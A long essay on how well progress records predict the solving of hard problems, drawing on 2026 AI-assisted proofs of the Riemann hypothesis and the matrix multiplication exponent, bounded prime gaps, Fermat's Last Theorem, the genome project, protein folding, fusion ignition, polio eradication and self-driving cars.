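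The October advance was of a different type. OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that month, and Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* lists the Riemann hypothesis among the problems on which they made progress. The new result was a zero-free strip, a vertical band of fixed width that contains no zeros, whereas earlier zero-free regions narrowed with height. The strip's width is a better measure of progress in one respect, since it allows no exceptions. By symmetry, a strip that reached from the edge to the critical line would prove the hypothesis. But even with a good measure, researchers need a method that can extend it that far, and the proof of the full hypothesis used a different approach.

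### The last six weeks of the proof

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis. He published the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Two independent groups announced the next day that they had full confidence in the proof, according to *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, a Wall Street Journal article syndicated in Hindustan Times.

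Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* traces the approach to Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting that resembles the whole numbers. Stepanov's proof relies on a technique from calculus that has no direct counterpart for whole numbers, so Alpöge and Claude replaced it with a long chain of transformations called theta lifts. Hindustan Times reports that Alpöge found the substitute and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be, whereas Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) credits Claude with the chain itself, after Alpöge had steered the work towards the right setting.

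Alpöge's announcement included a timeline, which he says Claude compiled, that runs from "Stepanov determinant" on 6 October to "GRH" on 16 November. GRH is the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a broader statement that the same method proves. Those 41 days are less than 0.1% of the 167 years since Riemann's paper.

That fraction is less informative than it looks, because the timeline starts with the idea that worked, a starting point chosen in hindsight. Alpöge had also prepared for the problem since his student days, so the timeline could just as well start a decade earlier. It still shows that a problem can go from a promising first step to a complete proof in six weeks, which is too short for a forecaster to get any warning from a yearly record.

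Alpöge's description of the end is more direct evidence of a speed-up. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". This change in who was doing most of the work could mean that the later steps were easier, that Claude was better at extending a long technical argument than at choosing one, or that Alpöge used more computing towards the end. He has not revealed his prompts or his computing budget, so nobody else can calculate progress relative to effort.

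Human effort on the Riemann hypothesis seems to have been low for most of its history, considering its fame. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that many experts spent little time on it directly because they saw no path to a solution. This fits the model of a funder who cuts spending when failure makes an approach look hopeless. It also means that mathematicians made fewer serious attempts than the decades without a proof suggest.

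### The matrix multiplication exponent

A matrix is a grid of numbers. The school method for multiplying two matrices with $n$ rows and $n$ columns takes $n^3$ multiplications. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written $\omega$, is the lowest power of $n$ that methods can get arbitrarily close to. It is at most 3, because the school method achieves that, and at least 2, because any method has to produce all $n^2$ numbers in the answer.

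In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. His method also works when the four entries are themselves matrices, so it can be repeated on smaller and smaller blocks. Each doubling of $n$ multiplies the work by 7 instead of 8, which lowers the exponent from 3 to $\log_2 7 \approx 2.807$. For matrices with 1,024 rows, Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones* compares 1.07 billion multiplications by the school method with 282 million by Strassen's.

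Many researchers expected the exponent of matrix multiplication to be exactly 2. Chris Umans told Quanta Magazine (2021) that it was hard to separate scientific from wishful thinking on the question, then said, "I want the exponent to be two because it's beautiful." The problem list *Matrix Multiplication*, last checked on 10 August 2026, still gave 2 as the running conjecture and listed "none known" under "endgame".

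Before OpenAI's breakthrough in the autumn, the best proven upper bound on the matrix multiplication exponent was 2.371177. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) proved it in August 2026, in a collaboration led by Google DeepMind, in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*. Press reports disagree about this record. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), a Russian news report, gives 2.371055 and dates it to 2024, while NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years* gives 2.371177 but attributes it to OpenAI. Zadeh (2026), in *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization*, lists the main bounds since 1969 and lowers the figure to 2.37115924. That paper is dated 6 October, four days after OpenAI's manuscript proving 9/4.

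The table uses these papers to show how far researchers had moved from 3 towards the endpoint by each date, as a fraction of the whole distance. One column uses the true endpoint, 9/4, and the other uses the endpoint that many expected.

| Date | Result by | Upper bound on $\omega$ | Share done if the endpoint is 9/4 | Share done if the endpoint is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Strassen | 2.8074 | 25.7% | 19.3% |
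| 1979 | Bini and colleagues | 2.7799 | 29.3% | 22.0% |
| 1981 | Schönhage | 2.522 | 63.7% | 47.8% |
| 1986 | Strassen | 2.479 | 69.5% | 52.1% |
| 1990 | Coppersmith and Winograd | 2.3755 | 83.3% | 62.5% |
| 2014 | Le Gall | 2.3729 | 83.6% | 62.7% |
| 2024 | Vassilevska Williams and colleagues | 2.3716 | 83.8% | 62.8% |
| August 2026 | Dupont and colleagues | 2.3712 | 83.8% | 62.9% |
| 24 September 2026 | OpenAI | 2.258 | 98.9% | 74.2% |
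| 2 October 2026 | OpenAI | 2.25 | 100% | 75.0% |

The record covered 83% of the true distance in the 21 years from Strassen's first result to Coppersmith and Winograd's, and about half a percentage point more in the next 36. Extrapolating the pace of those 36 years in August 2026 would have put the exponent at 9/4 in about 1,000 years and at 2 in about 3,100. OpenAI's manuscripts covered the remaining 16% of the distance within weeks.

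Li (2026), in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent*, separates two types of work that explain this shape: inventing a framework for turning a calculation into a bound on the exponent, and finding better calculations to use within an existing framework. Arnold Schönhage's 1981 framework made it possible to get better bounds by computing several unrelated matrix products together, and that step alone covered 34% of the distance to 9/4. Strassen introduced the laser method in 1986, and Coppersmith and Winograd widened its scope. All later records up to August 2026 came from refining the laser method.

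These refinements took more and more work. Dupont and colleagues expanded a search from about 25,000 adjustable numbers to 7 million, carried it out with machine-learning techniques, and then used AlphaEvolve, an AI system, to improve the search procedure. This lowered the exponent by 0.00016. Researchers also knew they were approaching a limit, because in 2015 Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall had proved that a broad generalisation of the laser method, applied to the usual starting point, could never lower the exponent below 2.3078.

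OpenAI's proof removed an obstacle that Coppersmith and Winograd had described in 1990. Strassen's 1986 construction produces many small matrix products that can't be directly combined into one large product, because an index that numbers the rows in one numbers the columns in another. The laser method discards enough of the products that the rest no longer overlap, which is wasteful. Li identifies the central part of the proof as a lemma that allows the products to be combined, with a loss that becomes negligible for large matrices. Applied to Strassen's construction with no other changes, the lemma gives 2.322 instead of 2.479, a better result than any refinement achieved in the next forty years.

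The field was therefore one idea away from a far better bound throughout a period when, judging by the record, it seemed nearly stuck. OpenAI's manuscripts show the same pattern on a smaller scale. The first improved the record only slightly, through an intricate analysis within the laser method. The second used the new idea and reached 2.258, and the third applied that idea to polynomial multiplication and reached 9/4.

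A later proof makes clear why the third manuscript stopped there. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, packs $c+2$ polynomial products into $c$ multiplications of slightly longer polynomials. Repeating the trick gives every exponent above

$$\frac{3}{2}\cdot\frac{\log\left(1+\frac{3}{c-1}\right)}{\log\left(1+\frac{2}{c}\right)}.$$

With $c = 10$ this is 2.367, already below the August record. With $c = 100$ it is 2.261, and as $c$ grows it approaches 9/4 from above.

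So in October, 9/4 looked like the limit of one more method, like the 68% ceiling in the zeta argument. Anyone who believed the true exponent was 2 would have thought that a quarter of the distance remained. On 24 November OpenAI published a proof that no method can do better. It shows that any arithmetic circuit for the task, meaning a fixed sequence of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions, needs at least $n^{9/4}/2$ multiplications or divisions, even if additions are not counted. The Lean version covers circuits without division. The proof is by contradiction. If matrix multiplication were faster, the circuits that check many separate lists for repeated entries could be compressed below a proven lower bound on their size.

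The upper bound had therefore been at its final value for 53 days before anyone knew it was final. The problem is solved only when the upper and lower bounds meet, and people had been watching only the upper one. The lower bound had no history of progress to extrapolate. It had been 2 from the beginning, simply because the answer has $n^2$ entries, and it moved to 9/4 in a single step. According to Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson was most surprised that a proof of any exponent above 2 was possible at all.

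While reading the manuscript of that proof, Ryan Williams and Or Zamir noticed that one of its intermediate steps gives a lower bound on circuits for finding repeated entries in a single list, a question that had been open since the early 1970s. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that OpenAI had not presented it as a separate result. A tracker of that older problem would have shown no progress until someone recognised the solution.

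### Bounded gaps between primes

The twin prime conjecture says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, like 11 and 13. A natural measure of progress is the smallest $H$ for which mathematicians have proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most $H$. Until 2013, nobody had proved this for any $H$, however large.

Mathematicians already knew what a proof still needed. In 2005 Daniel Goldston, János Pintz and Cem Yıldırım had shown that a finite bound would follow from slightly better information about how evenly primes fall into arithmetic progressions, such as 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on. Yitang Zhang proved a suitable version in 2013, which gave a bound of 70 million. He had made little attempt to make the bound small, and other mathematicians saw at once that they could tighten many of his steps. Polymath, a public online collaboration organised by Terence Tao, reduced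 the bound to 4,680 by the end of July.

In November 2013 James Maynard reached 600 with a different, simpler method, which Tao had found independently at about the same time. By April 2014 a second Polymath project had combined the ideas and reached 246, which was still the record ten years later.

Progress was extremely fast on any scale, but how near the end appears depends on the scale. Measured by subtraction, the move from 70 million to 246 covers 99.9997% of the distance to 2. On a logarithmic scale it covers 72%, and progress visibly slows, with 55 percentage points coming in roughly the first ten weeks, 12 in the next four months and 5 in the five months after that.

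Neither figure reflects the main difficulty, which is lowering the bound from 6 to 2. Even assuming a very strong unproved conjecture about primes in arithmetic progressions, the methods of 2014 would reach only 6. They are limited by what number theorists call the parity problem, because sieve methods of this kind cannot reliably tell numbers with an odd number of prime factors from numbers with an even number. Getting from 6 to 2 would be a small step on a chart, but it probably needs a new idea.

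Progress did speed up in 2013, and dozens of people joined the work within weeks. But the rapid gains mostly reflected how much room for improvement Zhang's first proof had left. One would expect quick improvements after a breakthrough whether or not its method can reach the goal.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem says that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solution in positive whole numbers when $n$ is greater than 2. For about 350 years, progress was measured by the exponents for which the theorem had been proved. Fermat proved it for $n = 4$ and Leonhard Euler for $n = 3$. By the 1850s Ernst Kummer had covered every exponent up to 100. Computers extended this to 125,000 in the 1970s and to 4 million by 1993. The record was accelerating, but a finite list of checked cases is almost no guide to how close a full proof is.

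In the mid-1980s Gerhard Frey suggested that a solution to Fermat's equation would give rise to an elliptic curve that violates the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture. Elliptic curves are a type of cubic equation that number theorists had studied for other reasons, and the conjecture links them to highly symmetric functions called modular forms. Jean-Pierre Serre made Frey's suggestion precise, and Ken Ribet proved the missing part in 1986. From then on, proving the conjecture for a large enough class of elliptic curves would also prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

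This did not change the list of exponents. Most experts also thought the new problem was out of reach, so it isn't obvious that a careful observer in 1986 should have expected a quick solution. But Andrew Wiles, who already worked on elliptic curves, dropped nearly everything else to pursue it. He announced a proof in June 1993. A referee's questions exposed a gap, which Wiles closed with Richard Taylor's help in September 1994. The eight years after Ribet's result are a small part of the problem's history, and about 15% of that time came after Wiles thought he had finished.

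Frey and Ribet's reduction replaced an isolated puzzle with a question at the centre of number theory, for which mathematicians were already developing tools. It also gave Wiles, a very capable mathematician, a reason to work on the problem. Extending the list of exponents could have done neither. Wiles worked mostly in secret, so a count of papers would have missed this increase in effort.

A running count can be informative once people know how to solve the problem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* charts the number of theorems Claude proved each day while translating a proof of the theorem into computer-checkable form, which took about eleven days in August 2026. Because mathematicians had already found a proof, Claude could list all the parts it still had to finish to complete the task.

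### When a record signals nearness

Before using a mathematical record to predict when a problem will be solved, an observer can check whether reaching the end value would settle the problem. It would for prime gaps, but not for the share of zeta zeros or the list of Fermat exponents. For matrix multiplication, the upper bound settles the problem only when a matching lower bound exists, so the gap between the two bounds is the safer measure. By that measure, the problem was 63% done in August 2026 and 75% done in October.

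It also matters whether the method behind recent gains can reach the goal. Mathematicians often know the answer because they can prove limits on their own methods, such as 68% for the zeros, 2.3078 for the laser method and 6 for prime gaps. If the limit falls short of the goal, the pace of recent gains helps predict when the record will stall, but is little help in predicting when someone will find the next method. Long stalls are equally hard to interpret. The best known bound on the exponent of matrix multiplication hardly moved for 36 years, although a short and powerful lemma could have been found at any point in that time.

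A precisely stated missing step may be a better sign than the record. Each of these problems offers an example:

| Missing step | When researchers had isolated it | When someone supplied it | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining the overlapping products in Strassen's construction | 1990 | 2026 | 36 years |
| Better information on primes in arithmetic progressions | 2005 | 2013 | 8 years |
| Enough of the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture to prove Fermat | 1986 | 1994 | 8 years |
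| Removing the Riemann hypothesis from an old argument about zeros | 2025 | 2026 | About 1 year |

The last row refers to the August result. Hugh Montgomery proved in 1973 that two thirds of the zeros are simple if the Riemann hypothesis is true. Goldston and Ade Irma Suriajaya had recently identified the one step where his proof needed the hypothesis, and asked what would follow without it. Claude used linear algebra to fill that gap. But waits of one to 36 years are too varied to predict a date from, and the table includes only steps that someone eventually supplied.

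The 2026 records may also have been evidence of who was working on the problems. The 25-point jump in August, after decades of small gains, did not bring the Riemann hypothesis closer by that method, yet the proof followed within fifteen weeks. People working with new AI models produced the jump, the proof, and the collapse of the matrix exponent in between. A forecaster who treated the August jump as evidence about the solver, rather than about the distance to a solution, would have had good reason to raise the yearly chance of solution for many hard problems at once. Zhang's jump in 2013 would not have justified that, because it came from one mathematician's work on one problem and there were no comparable jumps in unrelated records.

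## Scientific and engineering projects with a clear goal

Large scientific and engineering projects usually have a more direct measure of progress than mathematics, where a record can reach its end value without settling the problem. Project planners state a target and then count how much of it they have delivered. Three of the five projects below reached their targets. The other two, polio eradication and self-driving cars, came close quickly by some measures and have stayed close for a long time.

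### The human genome

The Human Genome Project, an international public effort, began in 1990 with a plan to read the roughly three billion chemical letters (bases) of human DNA in 15 years. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil often uses it to show how people misjudge exponential growth. According to Fortune, he said that only 1% was done after seven years and that critics called the goal impossible. Kurzweil considered the project about halfway done, because something that doubles every year gets from 1% to 100% in seven years.

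The table shows published counts converted to shares of three billion bases. Finished sequence has at most one error in 10,000 bases, while draft sequence is less accurate and has gaps.

| Date | Sequenced, including draft | Finished |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | – | About 1% (Kurzweil's figure) |
| Early 1999 | 16% | 9% |
| November 1999 | 33% | – |
| March 2000 | 73% | – |
| May 2000 | 85% | 20% |
| April 2003 | – | About 92% |
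| March 2022 | – | 100%, apart from the Y chromosome |

Kurzweil was right that reaching 1% did not mean the project needed another 700 years, but the finished share did not double steadily. Yearly doubling from 1% in 1997 would have given about 4% in 1999 and 8% in 2000, and the actual share was more than twice that in both years. Doubling took about a year between early 1999 and May 2000, and about 16 months from then until 2003. The percentage growth rate therefore fell slightly towards the end, although the share finished each year rose from about 10 percentage points to about 25.

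The low share in 1997 was also partly deliberate. The project spent its early years mapping the chromosomes and improving the machines, and left most of the sequencing until later. According to NHGRI, the American institute that funded much of the work, pilot projects to test large-scale sequencing methods began only about three years before the full effort started in 1999. An observer who knew the plan would have expected a small share at that stage, and could not have told from the 1% figure alone whether the project was on schedule or failing.

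Competition changed the pace in 1998, when the biologist Craig Venter launched Celera, a company that planned to sequence the genome in three years. The Scientist's *The Long Road to a Complete Human Genome* describes how the public consortium then moved its target for a working draft from December 2001 to spring 2000. Progress Educational Trust's *Human Genome Project on track for June* reports that both sides reached one billion bases at about the same time, and that the public total passed two billion four months later. Its previous doubling had taken about eight months, so draft sequencing accelerated even on a logarithmic scale. This resembles the model of a race in which both firms work harder when they are level.

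But the race also changed the target, and part of the acceleration came from postponing the slower work of finishing the sequence. Venter complained that the public data consisted mostly of short fragments whose positions were only roughly known. The Sanger Institute's *Public consortium launches final phase of human genome sequencing* (2000) gives his criticism some support, as it put the finished share at only about 20% when the draft covered 85%.

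Sequencing also became cheaper. It cost 20 to 30 cents per base in early 1999, and the Human Genome Project's *HGP Research Area* lists a cost below 9 cents by November 2002, along with a capacity of more than 1,400 million bases a year. That capacity is about nine times the average output of the pilot phase. Roughly three times as much could be sequenced per dollar, and the rest of the increase came from roughly tripling spending.

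The Human Genome Project declared success in April 2003, two years early. Its criterion was 95% of the gene-containing part of the genome, and it had finished 99% of that part. About 8% of the whole genome was still missing, mostly long stretches of repeated sequence. The machines of the time read DNA in short pieces, and pieces from a repeated stretch look so alike that a computer cannot tell where each belongs. The Telomere-to-Telomere consortium filled these gaps in 2022 with newer machines that read much longer pieces, and the Y chromosome followed in 2023. The first 92% had taken 13 years, and the last 8% took another 19. Whether the project sped up or slowed down near its end therefore depends on which date counts as completion.

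### Protein structure prediction

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and for half a century biologists tried to calculate that shape from its sequence of amino acids. Since 1994 a contest called CASP has measured their progress every two years. Its organisers give teams the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have worked out but not yet published, and independent assessors compare the teams' predictions with those structures.

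The main score runs from 0 to 100. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) explains that the score averages the shares of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their correct positions. A score around 20 is close to random, and 50 usually means that the overall fold is right. Above about 90, errors in the laboratory measurements become as important as errors in the prediction.

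Guinness World Records' *Highest Score at the CASP competition* lists a best median score of 47 in 1994 and about 60 in 2002, after which the score hardly changed for more than a decade. Scores for the hardest targets, proteins with no detectable relatives of known structure, changed most at the end. AIhub's *AlphaFold advances protein folding research* (2020) gives the best scores for difficult targets in the last three of these rounds, and the contest's organisers recorded how accurately the best team predicted which parts of a chain touch each other.

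| Round | Best score on the hardest targets | Precision of the best contact predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | – | Little above 20% |
| 2014 | – | 27% |
| 2016 | About 40 | 47% |
| 2018 | Just under 60 | 70% |
| 2020 | 87 | No noticeable change |

The score rose by about 19 points between 2016 and 2018 and about 28 between 2018 and 2020, so progress in points sped up. Progress was steady on a logarithmic scale, because the score rose by about 47% each time. On the log-odds scale, the second gain was twice as large as the first. These comparisons rest on only two gains, but on all three scales both were far larger than any in the preceding decade.

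Two changes of method explain the jumps. Biologists had long known that if two amino acids touch, a mutation in one is often matched by a mutation in the other, so comparing related proteins could reveal the contacts. Early attempts compared one pair at a time and confused direct contacts with indirect links. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2019) reports that precision stayed near 20% for many years, until statistical methods that considered all the pairs together brought the gains of 2014 and 2016. Neural networks produced the next rise, and in 2018 AlphaFold, from the AI company DeepMind, took first place by predicting distances as well as contacts.

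Contact precision almost doubled in 2016, which gave some warning of the large improvement in predicted structures two years later. But it stopped rising in 2020, when the structures improved most. DeepMind's new system, AlphaFold2, was trained to get the final structure right instead of optimising intermediate steps separately. Contact precision was tied to the earlier method, so it became a less informative measure of progress when the method changed.

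The last step was hard to forecast even with good data. In *AlphaFold at CASP13*, Mohammed AlQuraishi (2019), a biologist who also competed in 2018, calculated that progress had run at about twice its recent rate. He suggested that an average score of about 85 was conceivable in around five years if the new trend continued. AlphaFold2 passed that level on the hardest targets at the next contest, so his extrapolation was too slow even though it included the 2018 jump.

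It is harder to say whether progress rose relative to effort. The number of competing groups was almost the same in 2018 and 2020, at 98 and 97, so a rush of new teams can't explain the second jump. But CASP doesn't record staff or computing power, and DeepMind had a great deal of both. Other teams improved too. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021) found in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* that automatic prediction services in 2020 performed about as well as the best entries of 2018. That suggests DeepMind's ideas spread quickly, although the other teams remained far behind AlphaFold2.

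The completion date is again open to dispute. According to the 2019 overview, 2018 methods had essentially solved the prediction of a single protein's overall fold, provided enough related sequences were known. AlphaFold2 met the stricter standard of matching laboratory accuracy on about two-thirds of the targets in 2020. Groups of proteins that bind together were still difficult to predict that year. The Protein Structure Prediction Center, which runs CASP, reports that one measure of accuracy for these groups almost doubled in 2022.

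### Fusion ignition

The National Ignition Facility in California fires 192 laser beams at a small target containing hydrogen fuel. The laser energy produces X-rays that crush the fuel until its atoms fuse. Scientists measure the result as target gain, the fusion energy released divided by the laser energy delivered to the target. The facility adopted a gain above 1 as its standard for ignition.

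The facility had planned to achieve this by the end of September 2012. Its shots in 2011 and 2012 released a few kilojoules at most, less than 1% of the laser energy. The best yield rose to about 17 kilojoules in late 2013. *NIF achieves record double fusion yield* (2018) reported 54 kilojoules, twice the previous record, and the best yield rose faster after that.

| Date | Energy released (megajoules) | Target gain | Approximate doubling time since the previous row |
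|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.054 | 0.03 | – |
| Spring 2021 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 2 years |
| August 2021 | 1.35 | 0.7 | 2 months |
| December 2022 | 3.15 | 1.5 | 13 months |
| February 2024 | 5.2 | 2.4 | 19 months |
| April 2025 | 8.6 | 4.1 | 19 months |

*National Ignition Facility experiment puts researchers at threshold of fusion ignition* (Hall, 2021) reported that the August 2021 experiment produced eight times the yield of the previous spring. Physics World's *National Ignition Facility demonstrates net fusion energy gain in world first* reported the December 2022 shot that met the goal. In 2018, more than five years after the original deadline, the facility had reached 3% of the required gain. The facility achieved the remaining 97% in about four and a half years, most of it in a few months of 2021.

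The physics of burning fuel explains much of this. Fusion releases fast helium nuclei, which heat the surrounding fuel and cause more fusion. The fuel also loses heat and flies apart. Suppose, as a simplification, that each unit of fusion energy heats the fuel enough to release a further $f$ units. The total is then

$$1 + f + f^2 + f^3 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-f}.$$

Raising $f$ in equal steps from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 gives totals of 2, 2.5, 3.3, 5 and 10. Near the threshold at $f = 1$, a small improvement in the target has a very large effect. Above the threshold, the burn runs away until the fuel disperses, so the simple formula no longer applies. Scientists could therefore have improved the targets at a steady rate while the yield hardly moved at first and then shot up.

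Repeated shots show this sensitivity. When the laboratory tried to reproduce the August 2021 result, its best attempt released only about half as much energy. In February 2025, according to the technology site Notebookcheck, a new design released 5.0 megajoules. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), which runs the facility, reports that a second test of the improved design in April released 8.6 megajoules with almost the same laser energy. It attributes the difference to a better-made target and better laser delivery.

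Extra effort probably doesn't explain the jump, since the laboratory used the same laser throughout. Laser energy rose by less than a tenth between August 2021 and April 2025, while the yield rose more than sixfold. Effort-adjusted progress therefore increased sharply if effort is measured by laser energy. The steps between the shots in the table have grown in megajoules since August 2021, but on a logarithmic scale progress has been much slower since the threshold than before it.

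Further gains may depend on the equipment. *National Ignition Facility Update* (Brunton, 2026) describes increased damage to the laser's optics, which had forced a temporary limit on its energy by February 2026. The laboratory plans to raise the laser's maximum energy from 2.2 to 2.6 megajoules. None of this measures progress towards a power station. The laser draws about 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot, so even the 2025 record returned only about 3% of the electricity used.

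### Polio eradication

In 1988, when polio paralysed an estimated 350,000 people a year, the World Health Organization (WHO) set out to eradicate it by 2000. Outbreak News Today's *Afghanistan reports 4 more wild poliovirus* (2026) gives figures of about 20,000 cases a year in Pakistan in the early 1990s and 2,000 in Afghanistan. By 2000 the world total was about 700. The campaign had cut annual cases by 99.8% in twelve years, but 26 years later it is still working to eliminate the rest.

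WHO's *Polio Global update* (2026) lists the confirmed cases of wild polio in recent years:

| 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 176 | 140 | 6 | 30 | 12 | 99 | 52 |

By September 2026 there had been another 26 polio cases, 23 in Afghanistan and three in Pakistan, according to KabulNow's *Afghanistan Records Four New Polio Cases, Total Rises to 23, WHO Says* (2026).

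Progress slowed in points, as it had to once so few cases were left, but it also slowed on a logarithmic scale. Cases halved about every 16 months between 1988 and 2000, and about every six or seven years between 2000 and 2025. The 16-month figure overstates the early pace because the 1988 total of 350,000 is an estimate that includes unreported cases. Countries reported only about 35,000 cases that year, and starting from that number gives a halving time of a little over two years. The slowdown is large with either starting number, and yearly totals have shown no clear trend since 2018.

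Paralysis cases understate the spread of poliovirus because only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis. A year with six cases, such as 2021, can include a thousand or more infections, any of which can start a new outbreak. Extrapolating from that year's count would have wrongly predicted eradication almost at once. Laboratories also test sewage for the virus, and KabulNow reports 76 positive environmental samples in Afghanistan in the first months of 2026.

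The polio campaign depends more on delivering a vaccine than on discovering one. Doctors have had an effective oral vaccine since the early 1960s, but it is hard to reach every child, especially where fighting, bans on house-to-house vaccination or distrust keep vaccinators out. Progress in one district doesn't make the next one easier to enter, and travellers can bring the virus back to places that had eliminated it. Bukhari (2026), in *Wild Poliovirus Transmission Persists in Afghanistan and Pakistan*, also lists funding gaps and outbreaks of vaccine-derived virus elsewhere as obstacles. The oral vaccine can cause these outbreaks because it contains a weakened live virus, which can regain its strength if it circulates for long enough among unvaccinated people.

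Progress, measured by the fall in cases per dollar, has dropped close to zero. The campaign has cost roughly a billion dollars a year in its later phase, while yearly case totals have risen as often as they have fallen. This measure is a little unfair, because much of the money keeps the disease from returning to countries that have eliminated it. But a forecaster still has to account for that spending, since the campaign can't move all its staff to the last few districts.

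### Self-driving cars

In March 2004 DARPA, the American military's research agency, offered a million dollars to the team whose driverless vehicle finished a 142-mile course in the Mojave Desert the fastest. The best vehicle travelled a little over seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles completed a 132-mile course. In 19 months, the share of the course completed by the best vehicle rose from about 5% to 100%.

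The cars' reliability had improved by much less than those percentages suggest. Engineers often count reliability in "nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three, so each extra nine means a tenth as many failures. The distance before a serious failure rose from seven miles to at least 132, an improvement of about 18 times, or one and a quarter nines. According to *The March of Nines*, an essay in The Technium by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, human drivers cause an injury about once every million miles and a death about once every 100 million. Going from 132 miles to a million would take nearly four more nines, and reaching 100 million would take nearly six.

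These are different types of failure, so the arithmetic is only a rough guide, but it still shows why a successful demonstration was weak evidence that a product was near. Andrej Karpathy, who later led Tesla's self-driving work, rode in a Google car in about 2013. Electrek (2025) reports that the car drove around Palo Alto for half an hour without an intervention, and that Karpathy thought the technology was imminent. Engineers were still working on it twelve years later.

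Companies also announced dates for driverless taxis and missed them. General Motors' subsidiary Cruise planned to start a service in 2019 but postponed it that summer. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but it had none. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, did open a driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in 2020. By the end of 2025 it had a fleet of about 2,500 cars and was carrying paying passengers in several American cities.

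Whether that counts as completion depends on the goal. Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that self-driving was nowhere near done, because completion should mean that people at large no longer need a driving licence. He added that Waymo's service was uneconomic and that remote staff helped the cars more than passengers might think, though he admitted he knew little about how Waymo operates.

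Karpathy explains the delay by saying that each nine of reliability takes the same amount of work. If he is right, progress per unit of effort is steady on a logarithmic scale, like the error rate that halves every year, even though the first nine adds 90 percentage points and the fourth adds only 0.09. A team that needs six nines would have done a sixth of the work when its demonstration works 90% of the time.

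Kelly mentions a harsher version in which each nine takes ten times as much effort as the one before, so the sixth would take 90% of the total effort. Kelly's own forecast is milder. Waymo had spent about $25 billion, and Kelly expects full autonomy to take at least another decade and another $25 billion. If each nine cost the same amount, this forecast would hold only if Waymo needed about as many more nines as it already had.

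There is little evidence that each nine takes a fixed amount of work. Kelly attributes the rule to workplace folklore, and Karpathy was unsure whether five years at Tesla had produced two nines or three. As a crude check, teams gained a nine about every 15 months between the desert races, and at that rate the four nines still missing in 2005 would have arrived by about 2010. They did not, though driving in city traffic is also much harder than driving in an empty desert.

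Testing, at least, should take more miles as cars get safer. To show with 95% confidence that a car causes fewer than one death per 100 million miles, a company needs about 300 million miles without a death. Each further nine of reliability multiplies that distance by ten. Finding faults also takes longer, because engineers need ten times as many miles to see the same number of failures. A growing fleet or a realistic simulator can supply the extra miles, so the calendar time per nine doesn't have to rise tenfold.

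Waymo avoided part of the problem by choosing the areas where its cars would operate, mapping them in detail, and keeping people available to help remotely. This let it launch a service before it had solved driving in general, and leave the harder places for later.

### Late jumps and slow finishes

The table compares the pace near the end of each project. The genome has two rows because its two completion dates give opposite answers.

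| Project | In points | On a logarithmic scale | Per unit of effort | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genome, to 2003 | Sped up | Slowed slightly for finished sequence | Rose about threefold per dollar | Better machines, more money and a rival |
| Genome, 2003 to 2022 | Slowed | Slowed | Unknown | Repeated sequences that short reads could not place |
| Protein structures | Sped up | Steady (faster in log-odds) | Unknown, as CASP doesn't record computing | New methods |
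| Fusion ignition | Sped up | Sped up sharply in 2021, then slowed | Rose per unit of laser energy | Physical threshold |
| Polio | Slowed | Slowed | Fell | Places that vaccinators could not reach |
| Self-driving cars | Slowed | Steady if nines cost the same | Constant per nine, by assumption | Rare and varied failures |

The late jumps happened where one obstacle held back almost everything. Poor contact information limited predictions for most of the difficult proteins, so a better method improved them nearly all at once. *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi's account of the 2020 contest, notes that AlphaFold2 gave the best prediction for 88 of 97 protein targets. At the ignition facility, every improvement in the target or the laser contributed to the same reaction.

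Polio and self-driving cars involve many separate cases that all have to be dealt with, rather than a single obstacle of that kind. When people work on several subproblems in parallel, the last one takes a long time to solve even if it is no harder than the rest, and in practice the last ones usually are harder. Suppose that 90% of the cases each have a 50% chance of being fixed in a year, and the other 10% have a 5% chance. After five years, 89% of all the cases are fixed. The next five years fix only another 4.5%, even if the staff are just as competent and have grown in number, because nearly three-quarters of the remaining cases are the difficult kind.

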